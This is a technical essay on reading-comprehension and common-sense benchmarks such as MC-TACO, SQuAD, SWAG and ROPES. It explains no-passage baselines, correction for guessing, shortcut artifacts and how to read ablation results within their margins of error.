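Unit normalization converts times to their most natural unit, so "30 months" becomes "2.5 years". ESIM, an older neural network for comparing pairs of sentences, gets an F1 of 50.3%, only 0.5 points more than a program that accepts every candidate without reading anything. Always answering "likely" earns an exact match only when every candidate is likely, so this must be true of 12.1% of the test questions. By the same reasoning, the score for always answering "unlikely" means that another 17.4% have no likely candidates.

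The human figures come from one expert who answered 100 questions, seeing one candidate answer at a time. They show roughly how well one careful person agrees with the key, and there is no reason to treat them as a ceiling. The expert's exact-match score was 11.3 points below their F1 score, while BERT's was more than 26 points below its F1 score. Zhou and colleagues take the wider gap as a possible sign that BERT classified each answer separately, without using a consistent estimate of how long the event lasted.

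Exact match makes the five kinds of question hard to compare, because questions with more candidates are harder to get entirely right. *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision* (2020) gives BERT's exact match as 57.6% on stationarity and 33.4% on duration. Stationarity questions have about three candidates and duration questions more than nine. If a system labelled 90% of candidates correctly and its errors fell at random, it would get about 72% of stationarity questions exactly right (0.9 to the power of 3.1) but only about 37% of duration questions (0.9 to the power of 9.4). BERT's lower score on duration is therefore weak evidence that it had less knowledge of durations.

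### When the sentence changes the answer

The sentence in an MC-TACO item can still affect the correct answer. In one item, a woman meets her former lover Tom Ransome, "now a dissolute alcoholic". The question is how frequently Tom drinks, and the candidate answer "every other night" is labeled likely. When Gardner and colleagues (2020) changed the description to a man "who keeps very healthy habits", the correct label became unlikely, although the question and candidate answer stayed the same.

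Neither version states how often Tom drinks, so the reader has to supply that knowledge. This is gap filling, because the sentence determines which knowledge applies. With the Ratner question, by contrast, a reader who saw only "How long did the chairman speak?" would probably still choose 30 minutes and an hour, because the question already contains the two facts that matter, that someone spoke and that he was a chairman.

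Tom's item shows that some labels depend on the sentence, but not how many do. Gardner and colleagues wrote 646 such edited question-answer pairs, and a model's exact match fell sharply on them. These pairs can't give the proportion for the original benchmark, because the edits were designed to make the sentence matter, while the original sentences were drawn at random. Finding the proportion would require running the benchmark with the sentence removed. Zhou and colleagues report no such run in their paper or its appendix, where their BERT models always received the sentence together with the question, and no later paper appears to have published one.

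The closest available evidence comes from TRACIE, a later dataset about the order of events in short stories. Wenzel and Jatowt note that people who saw only a statement about the order of two events, without the story, judged 82.5% of the statements correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Common sense was enough for most of those items. MC-TACO's sentences are shorter than TRACIE's stories and leave out the answer by design, so a similar result would not be surprising, but it can't be inferred from the published scores.

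### Scores since 2019

GPT-4's 2023 results on MC-TACO, now mainly of historical interest, show how much a score depends on the test setup. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the sentence, the question and all the candidates in one prompt. Its exact match was 28.5% without worked examples and 50.2% with them. That year, Chu and colleagues reported an average exact match of 77.5% across the five kinds of question, also with worked examples.

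The two teams' results also differ on which kinds of question were hard for GPT-4. Duration was among the hardest in Qiu and colleagues' results, with about 40% exactly right, but the easiest in Chu and colleagues' results, at 92.8%. The teams prepared their tests independently, so the difference may come from the prompts, the selection of items or the way they extracted answers. The higher number is therefore not evidence of progress over the lower one.

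More recently, in February 2025, Kim and Hwang reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an exact match of 65.6% and an F1 of 73.3% when it saw all the candidates together and reasoned step by step. With their own method, it reached 66.2% and 80.2%. Their method has the model first invent and judge related answers. For a storm that supposedly lasted "6 years", for example, these might be "an hour", "a week" and "a month". The model then considers the original candidate in light of those judgements.

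Kim and Hwang also had GPT-4o judge each candidate separately, as the human expert had done in 2019. Reasoning step by step, it made at least one error on 49.7% of the questions, which implies an exact match of about 50%. It did roughly 15 points better when given the whole list, probably because a list lets a model compare the options. For example, "9 hours" looks less plausible next to "30 minutes" and "1 hour". The expert's 75.8% is therefore best compared with GPT-4o's 50%, or with the 65% that Kim and Hwang's method achieved with separate candidates.

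GPT-4o is several generations old, and its scores don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. A newer model might score higher partly because its training data included MC-TACO, which has been public since 2019, or because it trained on similar tasks. Qiu and colleagues found that Alpaca, a version of Meta's small LLaMA model with extra training in following instructions, got 30.0% of questions exactly right, compared with 20.2% for the original. They attribute Alpaca's strong performance to tasks about time in that training.

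### Claims that an MC-TACO score supports

A high score on MC-TACO is good evidence that a system shares ordinary expectations about time, or at least those of the people who labelled the answers. This applies when the system chooses among suggested answers, and it might do worse if it had to come up with a duration itself. Scores can also be used to compare two systems if both received the same questions in the same format and neither had seen the answers.

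The MC-TACO score is weak evidence of whether a system can find or follow what a text states. The construction rule excluded questions that the sentence answers, so a model that overlooked every stated time would lose no marks. If a newspaper reported that the chairman had spoken for nine hours, an unusually long time, a model that does very well on MC-TACO could still answer "1 hour" when asked how long the speech lasted. Someone choosing a model to read appointment times or dosing intervals from medical records would need a different test.

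Tom's item suggests a claim between these two, that a system can use a detail in the text to decide which common-sense knowledge applies. MC-TACO could support this claim if someone identified the questions whose answers change with the sentence and scored them separately. The published totals combine these questions with ones like the summer rain question.

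## Testing models without the passage

A no-passage test measures how many of a benchmark's questions a model can answer without the passages. The tester gives the model the questions without their passages and scores the answers as usual. The passage gain, which is accuracy with the correct passage minus accuracy without it, shows how much the passage helped. An auditor reading MC-TACO can see that the sentence about Gerald Ratner gives no speaking time, but can't see how many of the questions a model could answer without the sentences.

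*MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, reports an average accuracy of 73% with the document and 31% without it, a passage gain of 42 percentage points. Without the documents, a model could still name 2030 as the target year for malaria goals, but when asked for the number of obstacles in a text, it answered "many" instead of two.

### Running the test

A tester has five things to do:

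1. Decide what to remove. This is usually the whole passage, but it can be one part, as when the creators of ROPES withheld only the background paragraph.
2. Decide what to put in its place, which can be nothing, another question's passage or random words.
3. Retrain a model on questions without passages, or prompt a general-purpose model.
4. Work out the chance level for each type of question.
5. Run the same model on the same questions with and without the passage, keeping the worked examples and the scoring rule the same.

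The simplest way to test a prompted model is to delete the passage and any instruction to answer from it. A model that answers by selecting a span needs some text to select from, so the tester has to supply a substitute. A passage from another question reads naturally, but it may lead the model to a wrong answer where it would otherwise have guessed right. Random words avoid that problem but are unlike the text the model was trained on.

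A model trained with passages may do badly without them simply because the input is unfamiliar. To avoid this, researchers usually remove the same part from every training and test item, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from SWAG, a benchmark in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a sentence from four options. When tested without the opening sentence, BERT scored 71.7% after training on complete items and 74.9% after training on items that also lacked that sentence.

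A retrained model's score mostly reflects clues in the wording of the questions, while a prompted model's score mostly reflects stored knowledge. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) prompts five general-purpose models with SQuAD questions without the passages. Each prompt starts with two sample questions with short answers so that the models reply briefly.

*NanoKnow* (2026) tests small models on SQuAD questions under three conditions: with no passage, with SQuAD's passage, and with about 200 words of the models' training text that contain the answer. If a model succeeds only when given the training text, the fact was in its training data but the model could not recall it.

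People can also be tested without the passage. Annotators for *OKBench* (2025), which asks about recent events, got 10% of the questions right before reading the article and all of them right afterwards. This shows that the questions are clear and that the annotators did not already know most of the answers. A language model is trained on far more text than they have read, so it has to be tested separately.

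### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score is then the share it knows plus its lucky guesses:

score = k + (1 − k) × chance

Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

k = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a model gets 55% of four-option questions right without the passage, then *k*, the estimated share it could answer without reading or guessing, is (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40. Guessing on the other 60% would be right one time in four, which accounts for the remaining 15 points.

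The correction matters most when benchmarks have different chance levels. Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT with passages and tested it without them. The next table applies the correction to the scores they report.

| Benchmark | Chance level (%) | With passage (%) | Without passage (%) | Without passage, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (simple stories) | 25 | 87.8 | 32.5 | 10 |
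| ARC (science exams) | 25 | 52.7 | 40.3 | 20 |
| RACE (English exams) | 25 | 68.8 | 41.0 | 21 |
| MultiRC (short texts) | 50 | 78.0 | 61.7 | 23 |
| SWAG (sentence continuations) | 25 | 85.4 | 71.7 | 62 |

MultiRC and RACE are nearly equal after the correction, although their uncorrected scores are 61.7% and 41.0%. SWAG is the outlier, since BERT could answer most of it without seeing the sentence it was supposed to continue.

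The formula assumes that a model either has the knowledge to answer a question or guesses at random among all the options. A model that could only rule out two of the four options on every question would average 50% by guessing between the other two. The formula would convert that score to 33% known, although the model could not identify any answer without guessing. The corrected figure also doesn't separate knowledge from clues in the wording. BERT chose the right answer on RACE 34.9% of the time when it was given only the options. That is 9.9 points above chance, which is more than half of its lead over chance in the no-passage test.

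When a benchmark mixes formats, its chance level is the average of the chance levels of all its questions. If a test has 20 yes/no questions, 30 with four options and 50 free-response questions that nobody could guess, blind guessing would earn an average of 10 + 7.5 + 0 points out of 100, or 17.5%. Correcting for chance separately in each format is safer, because one average can hide a group of questions that the model answers easily.

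### The first tests across several benchmarks

Creators of reading benchmarks often did not report how well a model did without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the missing tests on five popular benchmarks. They gave three strong models of the time random text in place of the passages. Where a model had to choose its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among the random words.

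| Benchmark | Model | With passage (%) | Without passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 1 | Memory network | 100 | 18 |
| bAbI, task 18 | Memory network | 93 | 91 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated attention reader | 74.9 | 50.6 |
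| CNN | Gated attention reader | 77.8 | 25.6 |
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 |

bAbI consists of 20 tasks that a program generated from templates, with a vocabulary of only 150 words. Task 1 clearly needs its passages and task 18 hardly needs them at all, so a single average for bAbI would have hidden the problem. Kaushik and Lipton also ran the reverse test, in which they kept the passages and assigned the questions at random. On 14 of the 20 tasks, the model still got more than half of the answers right.

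The Children's Book Test takes 20 consecutive sentences from a book as the passage and deletes a word from the 21st. The model chooses the missing word from ten candidates, so random guessing would get 10% right. A missing preposition usually depends on the words right beside it. The memory network did slightly better on prepositions and verbs without the passage than with it.

The passage gain also depends on the model. On the same missing-name questions, it was 6 points for the memory network and 24 points for the gated attention reader. The memory network was a poor reader, so it gained little from having the story. A small passage gain can therefore mean either that the questions don't need the passage or that the model can't use it, and a tester should try a strong reader before concluding that the questions are at fault.

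Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank benchmarks. It pairs news articles with summary sentences that are missing a name, and its creators replaced all the names with placeholders so that models could not rely on background knowledge about particular people. Who-did-What, a similar benchmark, left the names in. The gated attention reader scored 67.0% on it with the article and 41.8% without, and Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the model had memorised facts about the people.

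However, part of the contrast comes from the number of options. A CNN passage contains about 26 candidate names, while a Who-did-What question offers about 3.5, so chance is roughly 4% on CNN and 29% on Who-did-What. Corrected for chance, accuracy without the passage is about 23% on CNN and 18% on Who-did-What, which means models could answer at least as much of CNN without it. CNN's advantage is that the passage adds 52 points, compared with 25 for Who-did-What.

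Kaushik and Lipton asked the creators of new benchmarks to publish how models score without the question and how they score without the passage. They acknowledged that some creators might not want to, because a dataset paper may be easier to publish without unfavourable results.

### Why SQuAD seemed impossible to guess

The fall from 79.1% to 4.0% led Kaushik and Lipton to call SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed". But the test itself caused part of the fall. QANet answers by marking where a span begins and ends, so without the passage it could not simply produce the word "gravity". It had to find the word among random words that also included the answers to other questions. Kaushik and Lipton themselves attributed the very low score to this format. QANet also predates today's large language models and had little stored knowledge to help it identify the right word.

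*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) trains BART, a model that generates its own answers, on SQuAD's questions and answers without the passages. This is called closed-book question answering.

By 2026, models could answer many of SQuAD's questions without the passages. *Knowledgeless Language Models* compares ordinary models with counterparts trained on anonymised text and reports SQuAD scores with and without the passages.

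| Model | With passage (%) | Without passage (%) | Passage gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 135 million weights | 15.2 | 11.2 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 55.9 | 33.4 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary, 3 billion | 50.5 | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Anonymised, 1.7 billion | 59.8 | 1.8 | 58.0 |
| Anonymised, 3 billion | 53.9 | 1.9 | 52.0 |

These figures are accuracies, so the closest comparison is with QANet's exact-match score without the passage, which was 0.6%, rather than its F1 of 4.0%. The 2026 paper does not state how closely an answer had to match the key. A lenient rule would raise its scores, but scoring is very unlikely to account for the difference between 0.6% and 39.7%.

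Habits of wording don't explain the ordinary models' success without passages either. All the models were trained further on SQuAD's own training questions, so the anonymised ones could have learned the same habits, yet they scored below 2%. Replacing names in the test questions could make it hard to answer with a real name, but the anonymised models still averaged only 2.9% across SQuAD and another benchmark of facts when the paper left the names in. Most of the ordinary models' success must therefore come from facts they had stored.

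With the passage, the two models with three billion weights score only 3.4 points apart. The ordinary model could have answered from memory most of the questions it got right, while the anonymised model had to find nearly every answer in the text, so their similar scores don't show that they read equally well.

More training text did not always help a model answer without the passage. The ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights scored 33.4% without passages after training on 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but only 27.5% after training on 20 billion. Wikipedia made up nearly 90% of the smaller collection, while the larger one mixed Wikipedia with web pages, books and news. This is a likely reason for the difference, since SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia articles, although the model's score with the passage also fell.

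*SAGE-QA* (2026) notes that exact match rejects even valid paraphrases. This can make the gain from having the passage look larger than it is, because a model with the passage can copy the annotators' wording, while a model answering from memory has to find its own. If the model answering from memory gives the right answer in different words, the tester will wrongly count the question as one that needs the passage. Testers should therefore read a sample of the answers marked wrong in the no-passage run, or use a scoring method that accepts paraphrases in both runs.

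### What one success or failure proves

Sugawara and colleagues removed one feature at a time, such as word order, to find out which skills a benchmark's questions require. Their reasoning also applies to deleting the whole passage, which is the most drastic removal. If even one model answers a question correctly both with the full text and without the feature, the question can be answered without that feature. If a model fails after the removal, that shows only that this model needed the feature, and a different model might not.

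Lucky guesses limit the first half of this argument. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time, and if ten such models guess independently, at least one will be right on about 94% of the questions. Counting a question as answerable without the passage whenever any one model gets it right could therefore flag nearly every question, even if all the models were guessing. The argument is sound for a whole set of questions if the score is clearly above chance, and for a single question only if the model gets it right repeatedly or the answer is hard to guess.

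Sugawara and colleagues tested BERT on ten datasets. In one experiment they removed function words such as "the" and "of", leaving only the content words, which carry most of the meaning. In others they shuffled words or sentences.

| What BERT received | SQuAD 1.1 (F1, %) | RACE (accuracy, %) | Average share of original score kept, ten datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 91.5 | 68.8 | 100 |
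| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 66.8 | 95.4 |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 62.0 | 89.2 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7 | 78.5 |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 | 51.7 | 61.6 |

Most of the questions that BERT could answer did not require it to work out the grammar of a sentence. In Marta's story, for example, a reader who saw only "loaves", "oven", "ferry", "three hours late" and "smoke", in any order, would still conclude that the loaves had burned. That reader would need the passage's words and some knowledge of ovens, but could not tell who did what to whom. A benchmark can therefore pass the no-passage test and still require very little reading.

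BERT had trained on normal text, so these scores may underestimate what a model could do with the altered passages. When Sugawara and colleagues retrained it on them, it kept 92.5% of its original score with only content words and 91.8% with the words shuffled within each sentence. The second figure may be too high. To keep answers whole in the span datasets, the researchers cut the text into pieces the same length as the answer before shuffling, and a retrained model could have learned to use that length as a clue. On one dataset, HotpotQA, the retrained model scored higher on sentences shuffled this way (66.8%) than BERT had on the original text (63.6%), which is hard to explain if shuffling only removed information.

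The researchers also tested people on altered versions of 20 SQuAD and 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly in their original form. With only the content words left, people could answer all of the SQuAD questions and 95% of the RACE questions. When the words were shuffled across each whole RACE passage, people could answer only 30% of the questions, while BERT got 75% right. The sample is tiny, but a gap that large suggests that BERT was using clues in the answer options that people did not notice.

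### Why a low score does not certify a benchmark

A low score without the passage does not prove that a benchmark tests reading. Feng and colleagues show why using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence serves as the passage.

Feng and colleagues made three copies of every sentence pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its first sentence with that label. A model given only the second sentence can do no better than chance, because the same input has three different correct answers. A model given both sentences can get every answer right by copying the label. The altered dataset therefore passes the test of withholding the first sentence, even though it requires no understanding.

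Testing the first sentence on its own would expose that trick, so Feng and colleagues built a version in which neither sentence alone reveals the answer. They added a code word to each sentence. If the first sentence has the code word A, then B in the second means "follows", D means "neither" and F means "contradicts". Other code words in the first sentence change what B, D and F mean, so a model needs both sentences to read the code.

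These datasets are artificial, but SNLI contains a milder form of the problem. BERT classified 88.3% of the pairs correctly with both sentences and 70.1% with only the second. When Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the first sentence, accuracy rose to 74.6%. In one pair, that noun was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying." The word "camera" does not establish whether the boy is crying, but children near a camera tend to be smiling in the training data, so the model correctly chose "contradicts".

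SQuAD also allows a shortcut that a no-passage test can't detect, because the shortcut depends on the passage. QANet did poorly on SQuAD's questions without the passage, but Sugawara and colleagues found that BERT could answer many of them without access to any word's meaning. They replaced every word in the passage and the question with a code for its part of speech and a number, such as "noun27", and trained BERT on the result. It still reached an F1 of 61.2%, presumably by matching patterns in the question to patterns in the passage.

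A low score may also not hold for newer models. SWAG's creators chose its wrong options so that a group of simpler models, some of which saw only part of the item, could not spot the right one. BERT later scored 74.9% without the opening sentence. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that BERT had an unfair advantage, because a language model trained on the same collection of books as BERT had written SWAG's options. Whatever the reason, the test should be repeated with each new generation of models.

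### Refusals and forced guesses

Current models often reply that they cannot answer without the document. That may be the best reply for a user, but scoring it as wrong lowers the no-passage score and raises the passage gain. In the tests on Bangladeshi customs rules by Sobhani and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 25.9% without the documents, the second-lowest score of nine models, and 64.4% with them, the second-highest. GPT-5.2 went from 35.4% to 68.5%. Claude gained more, 38.5 points against 33.1, but it had often declined to answer without the documents, so the difference doesn't show that it made better use of them.

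Refusals can also raise a score. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, and "no answer" was the correct response to about half of the questions in the version that Sugawara and colleagues tested. When they deleted every word of the questions, BERT predicted "no answer" every time and scored 50.1%. A model that declined every question in a no-passage test would score about the same.

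One solution is to forbid refusals. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents. Its no-document prompt required six models to answer every question, choosing at random on yes/no questions and making their best guess at names and dates. The models got between 9.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 15.2% (GPT-5) right.

Two-way questions, which ask for a yes or no or name two options, inflated these scores. They accounted for 32 of Claude Haiku's 45 correct answers and 34 of GPT-5's 75. The paper attributes about 3 points of the 11.2% average to chance and the remaining 8 to memory. To estimate chance, it counts half of each model's correct two-way answers as lucky guesses. That is probably too low, because a model that guessed blindly would get about half of all the two-way questions right, and all of those correct answers would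 be luck. If the test had 50 such questions, the model would get about 25 right, or about 5% of the test. The clearest evidence of memory is correct answers that a model could hardly have guessed, such as the year the restaurant Chicken Annie's Original opened. On average, correct answers of this kind made up 5.1% of the test.

*RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, instead told three models to rely on what they knew and to abstain unless they were confident. It removed every question that at least two of them answered correctly, which came to 190 of 1,604, or 11.8%. That is close to the 11.2% from the PDF benchmark, but the two figures measure different things. *RECON*'s rule removes questions that models confidently know and leaves in those they could answer with a good guess. Forcing models to guess is more useful for judging a benchmark because it shows how high they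 could score without reading, provided that the tester corrects for chance. A tester who allows refusals should at least report how many there were.

A chance level of 50% may be too low for two-way questions. One task in Sobhani and colleagues' benchmark asks whether a statement about a customs rule is accurate. Slightly more than half of the statements contain an error, so always answering "inaccurate" would score 51.6%. Without the documents, the nine models averaged 55.6%, and two scored below 51.6%. Correcting for guessing with 51.6% as the baseline reduces the average to about 8%. The models also labeled most of the accurate statements "inaccurate", so their high rate of catching errors came mostly from a tendency to give that answer.

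### Comparing the answers question by question

The passage gain is a net figure, because adding the passage can correct some answers and make others wrong. For example, a model can answer a question correctly from memory but get it wrong after misreading the passage. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy differences in general, which equal gains minus losses.

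Sobhani and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions with and without the document, then pooled the results for all nine models. The models answered 33.9% of questions correctly without the document, another 37.0% only with the correct document, and 29.2% incorrectly both times. But on 5.5% of all questions, they were right from memory and wrong with the document. In one case, Gemini correctly recalled that a set of rules took effect on June 5, 2016, then misread a date in the official notice and answered June 2. The net gain from the documents was therefore 31.5 points, the 37.0 points gained minus the 5.5 lost.

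Comparing a model's answers with and without the passage doesn't show how it reached the ones it got right both times. A good score without the passage shows that the questions contain clues or that the model knows the facts, but the model may still read the passage when it has it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with raising this question about models trained on complete items and proposing to settle it by altering the input. For example, if a model already knows that a duty rate is 10%, changing the rate to 15% in the document and asking again would show whether the model was using the document or its own knowledge.

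## Interpreting an unclear result in ROPES

Each ROPES passage consists of a background paragraph that states a causal rule and a situation to which the rule applies. When Lin and colleagues removed the background and kept the situation, the F1 of their larger model fell by 15.0 points on the development questions but by only 0.7 on the test questions. A large drop suggests that the model needed the background, so the two results conflict.

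### A textbook rule and an invented situation

One background passage in ROPES explains that early flowers attracted insects and other animals, which spread pollen more efficiently than wind did, and that plants evolved brightly colored petals to attract these animals. In the situation, a park guide tells a visitor that category A flowers spread their pollen by wind and category B flowers by animals. The question is which category is more likely to have brightly colored petals, and the answer is category B.

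A reader needs the situation to answer this question, because the two categories exist only in John's story. But the rule about pollinators is in biology textbooks, so a reader who remembers it can answer without the background passage. Although ROPES supplies the kind of knowledge that MC-TACO leaves out, a model may therefore already have it.

That risk comes from the way Lin and colleagues found the rules. They searched science textbooks and Wikipedia for paragraphs with words such as "causes", "leads to" and "increases", then discarded by hand any that stated no relation. More than 1,000 paragraphs remained, nearly all about physical or life science, and online workers used 588 of them. Each worker chose from five background paragraphs at a time, invented situations and wrote questions that were supposed to require both the background and the situation. Lin and colleagues encouraged workers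 to write questions in pairs, where a small change reverses the answer. Changing "more likely" to "less likely" in the flower question makes category A correct. The answer is always a span from the situation, such as "category B", or from the question, such as "more" when the question asks whether something is more or less efficient.

The background doesn't supply everything a reader needs, either. Lin and colleagues examined 100 questions and found that 13 required a common-sense fact to connect the rule to the situation. In one, the background states that turning a liquid into a solid removes energy from it, and the situation describes someone putting a filled ice tray in the freezer. The reader has to know that making ice turns a liquid into a solid. In another 20 questions, the background and situation describe the same thing in very different words. The sample is small, so the true share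 of questions that need common sense could be from about 8% to 21%.

### Scores without the background

Lin and colleagues removed the backgrounds to look for annotation artifacts, patterns in the question writers' work that give away answers. They used a smaller and a larger version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

| System | Development EM (%) | Development F1 (%) | Test EM (%) | Test F1 (%) |
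|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 38.0 | 53.5 | 35.8 | 45.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, no background | 40.7 | 59.3 | 33.7 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.7 | 70.2 | 55.4 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, no background | 48.7 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| People | – | – | 82.7 | 89.0 |

The researchers report the numbers but don't interpret the difference between the two sets. They also don't say whether they retrained the models without the background paragraphs or only removed the paragraphs at test time, which could have confused models trained on longer input. They didn't test people without the background paragraphs, and such a test would have shown how many of the rules are common knowledge.

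The small change in the test score has at least three possible explanations. RoBERTa-large may have already learned the rules, making the paragraph unnecessary. It may have been so close to guessing that it used neither the paragraph nor its background knowledge. Or the paragraph may have helped, but differences between the test and development questions may have hidden the effect.

RoBERTa-base was probably too weak to use the background paragraph. Its F1 rose on both sets when the background was missing, and it got well under half of the questions exactly right in every condition, although most have only two sensible answers. The memory network on the Children's Book Test also gained little from a text it could hardly use.

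Interpreting RoBERTa-large's scores requires an estimate of what guessing would score. *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* reports that the correct answer was among the model's three best candidates 97.4% of the time on the development set, so a coin flip between two options would give an exact match of about 49%. RoBERTa-large scored 48.7% without the background paragraph and 59.7% with it. The model did no better than a coin flip on these questions until it had the paragraph, which is strong evidence against both the idea that it already knew the rules and the idea that it could not use them at all.

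On the test set, the model's three best candidates included the correct answer only 80.2% of the time. Guessing between the two options would score between 40% and 50%. The figure would be closer to 40% if the model had failed to recognize the options in the remaining cases, and closer to 50% if it had listed several versions of the wrong one. RoBERTa-large scored 53.6% without the background, slightly more than guessing would explain.

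Those extra points could come from knowledge the model had before fine-tuning or from the training questions. Lin and colleagues count 588 different backgrounds in the whole dataset, and *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* reports 513 in the training set and 171 in the test set. If both counts are right, at most 75 backgrounds are missing from the training set, so at least 96 of the 171 test backgrounds also occur there. A model tested without the paragraph about pollinators might therefore have been trained on other questions about pollinators.

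### Partial credit for the wrong village

F1 makes the comparison harder because the credit for a wrong answer depends on how the options are worded. A model that answers "Village A" when the correct answer is "Village B" gets an F1 of about 67%, because SQuAD's scoring rule drops the "A" as an article. If the options are "more" and "less", the wrong one scores zero. Random guessing between two options therefore averages an F1 of about 83% on questions about Village A and Village B, but 50% on questions about more and less. If a third of the questions had labels like "Village A" and "Village B", guessing would score about 61% overall, almost exactly what RoBERTa-large scored on the test set.

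RoBERTa-base shows how partial credit can obscure the result of an ablation, an experiment that removes one part to see whether it matters. Without the background, its test F1 rose by 0.6 points while its exact match fell by 2.1, because it gave fewer correct answers but received more partial credit. Exact match is the better measure for ROPES, although it isn't perfect. SQuAD's rule ignores the word "a", so a model that answered just "village" would get full marks where the key was "Village A".

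### The margin of error

In exact match, the background was worth 1.8 points to RoBERTa-large on the test set and 11.0 on the development set. To judge whether 1.8 points differs from zero, start with the sampling error of a single score. If all 1,710 test questions were independent and the model got 55% right, the standard error would be:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,710) = 0.012, or 1.2 points

That gives a 95% margin of about ±2.4 points. But the questions are not independent, because workers wrote them about only 300 situations, an average of 5.7 questions each. A model that misunderstands the situation about John's flowers is likely to get several questions wrong. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per situation and ρ is the correlation between results on questions about the same situation. Nobody has published ρ for ROPES. If ρ is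 a moderate 0.2, the margin grows to ±3.3 points. If the model always got either all or none of a situation's questions right, the margin would be ±5.6 points.

The difference between two runs has its own margin, which depends on how often one run is right where the other is wrong. Two models that guess independently disagree in this way on about half of the questions. Using that figure as a cautious assumption, along with the same correlation, gives these ranges:

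| Set | Gain from the background (exact match, points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 11.0 | 5.7 to 16.3 |
| Test | 1.8 | −2.9 to 6.5 |

The test result is therefore compatible both with no benefit from the background paragraph and with a benefit of six points, so it doesn't show that the paragraph was unnecessary.

These ranges don't account for variation from retraining the model. Ren, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Reasoning over Paragraph Effects in Situation*, rebuilt the RoBERTa baseline and got a development exact match of 69.0%, compared with the original 59.7%. Their test score, 55.2%, was almost the same as before. The 9.3-point difference between the two versions is nearly as large as the 11-point drop that Lin and colleagues found when they removed the background. F1 was steadier, at 71.1% in the new version and 70.2% in the original,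 so the 15-point fall in development F1 without the background is probably not due to chance variation in training. But Lin and colleagues report only one result for each condition, and several runs of each would have made the comparison much more convincing.

### Two people wrote the test

The development and test sets differ because different people wrote them. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues divided ROPES by situation, and models scored highly. The researchers attributed the high scores to a few prolific workers whose habits appeared in both the training and test questions, so they assigned seven workers to the training set, two to the development set and two others to the test set.

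They were following the advice of *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which studied three other datasets written by online workers. Adding the identity of each question's writer to BERT's input raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from their questions alone. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and BERT identified that person's questions with an F1 of 0.80.

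Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, it scored 12 to 23 points lower for each of the five groups of new writers than it did when the data were split at random. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

New writers might simply have written harder questions. To check this, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training set. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. If difficulty were the only problem, accuracy would have stayed low, so BERT must have benefited from getting used to the writer.

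Separating the writers prevents a model from profiting in this way, but with two people per set, the habits of those two can dominate the results. *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* found a large difference in the grammar of the answers:

| Type of answer | Example | Training (%) | Development (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | plant B | 84.2 | 85.2 | 47.2 |
| Verb phrase | increase | 3.4 | 1.2 | 17.4 |
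| Adjective phrase | lower | 9.2 | 10.3 | 19.4 |
| Adverb phrase | more easily | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| Other | yes | 0.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 |

Answers that are noun phrases mostly come from the situation, while other answers usually come from the question. A model fine-tuned on ROPES learns to copy from the situation, but about half of the test items require it to copy from the question. The baseline model got 60.0% of noun phrases exactly right but only 38.1% of verb phrases, which tend to be longer. Weighting its accuracy on each answer type by how common that type is in each set gives about 60% for the development set and 56% for the test set, close to the actual scores of 59.7% and 55.4%. The change in answer types can therefore explain most of the difference between the sets when the model has the whole passage.

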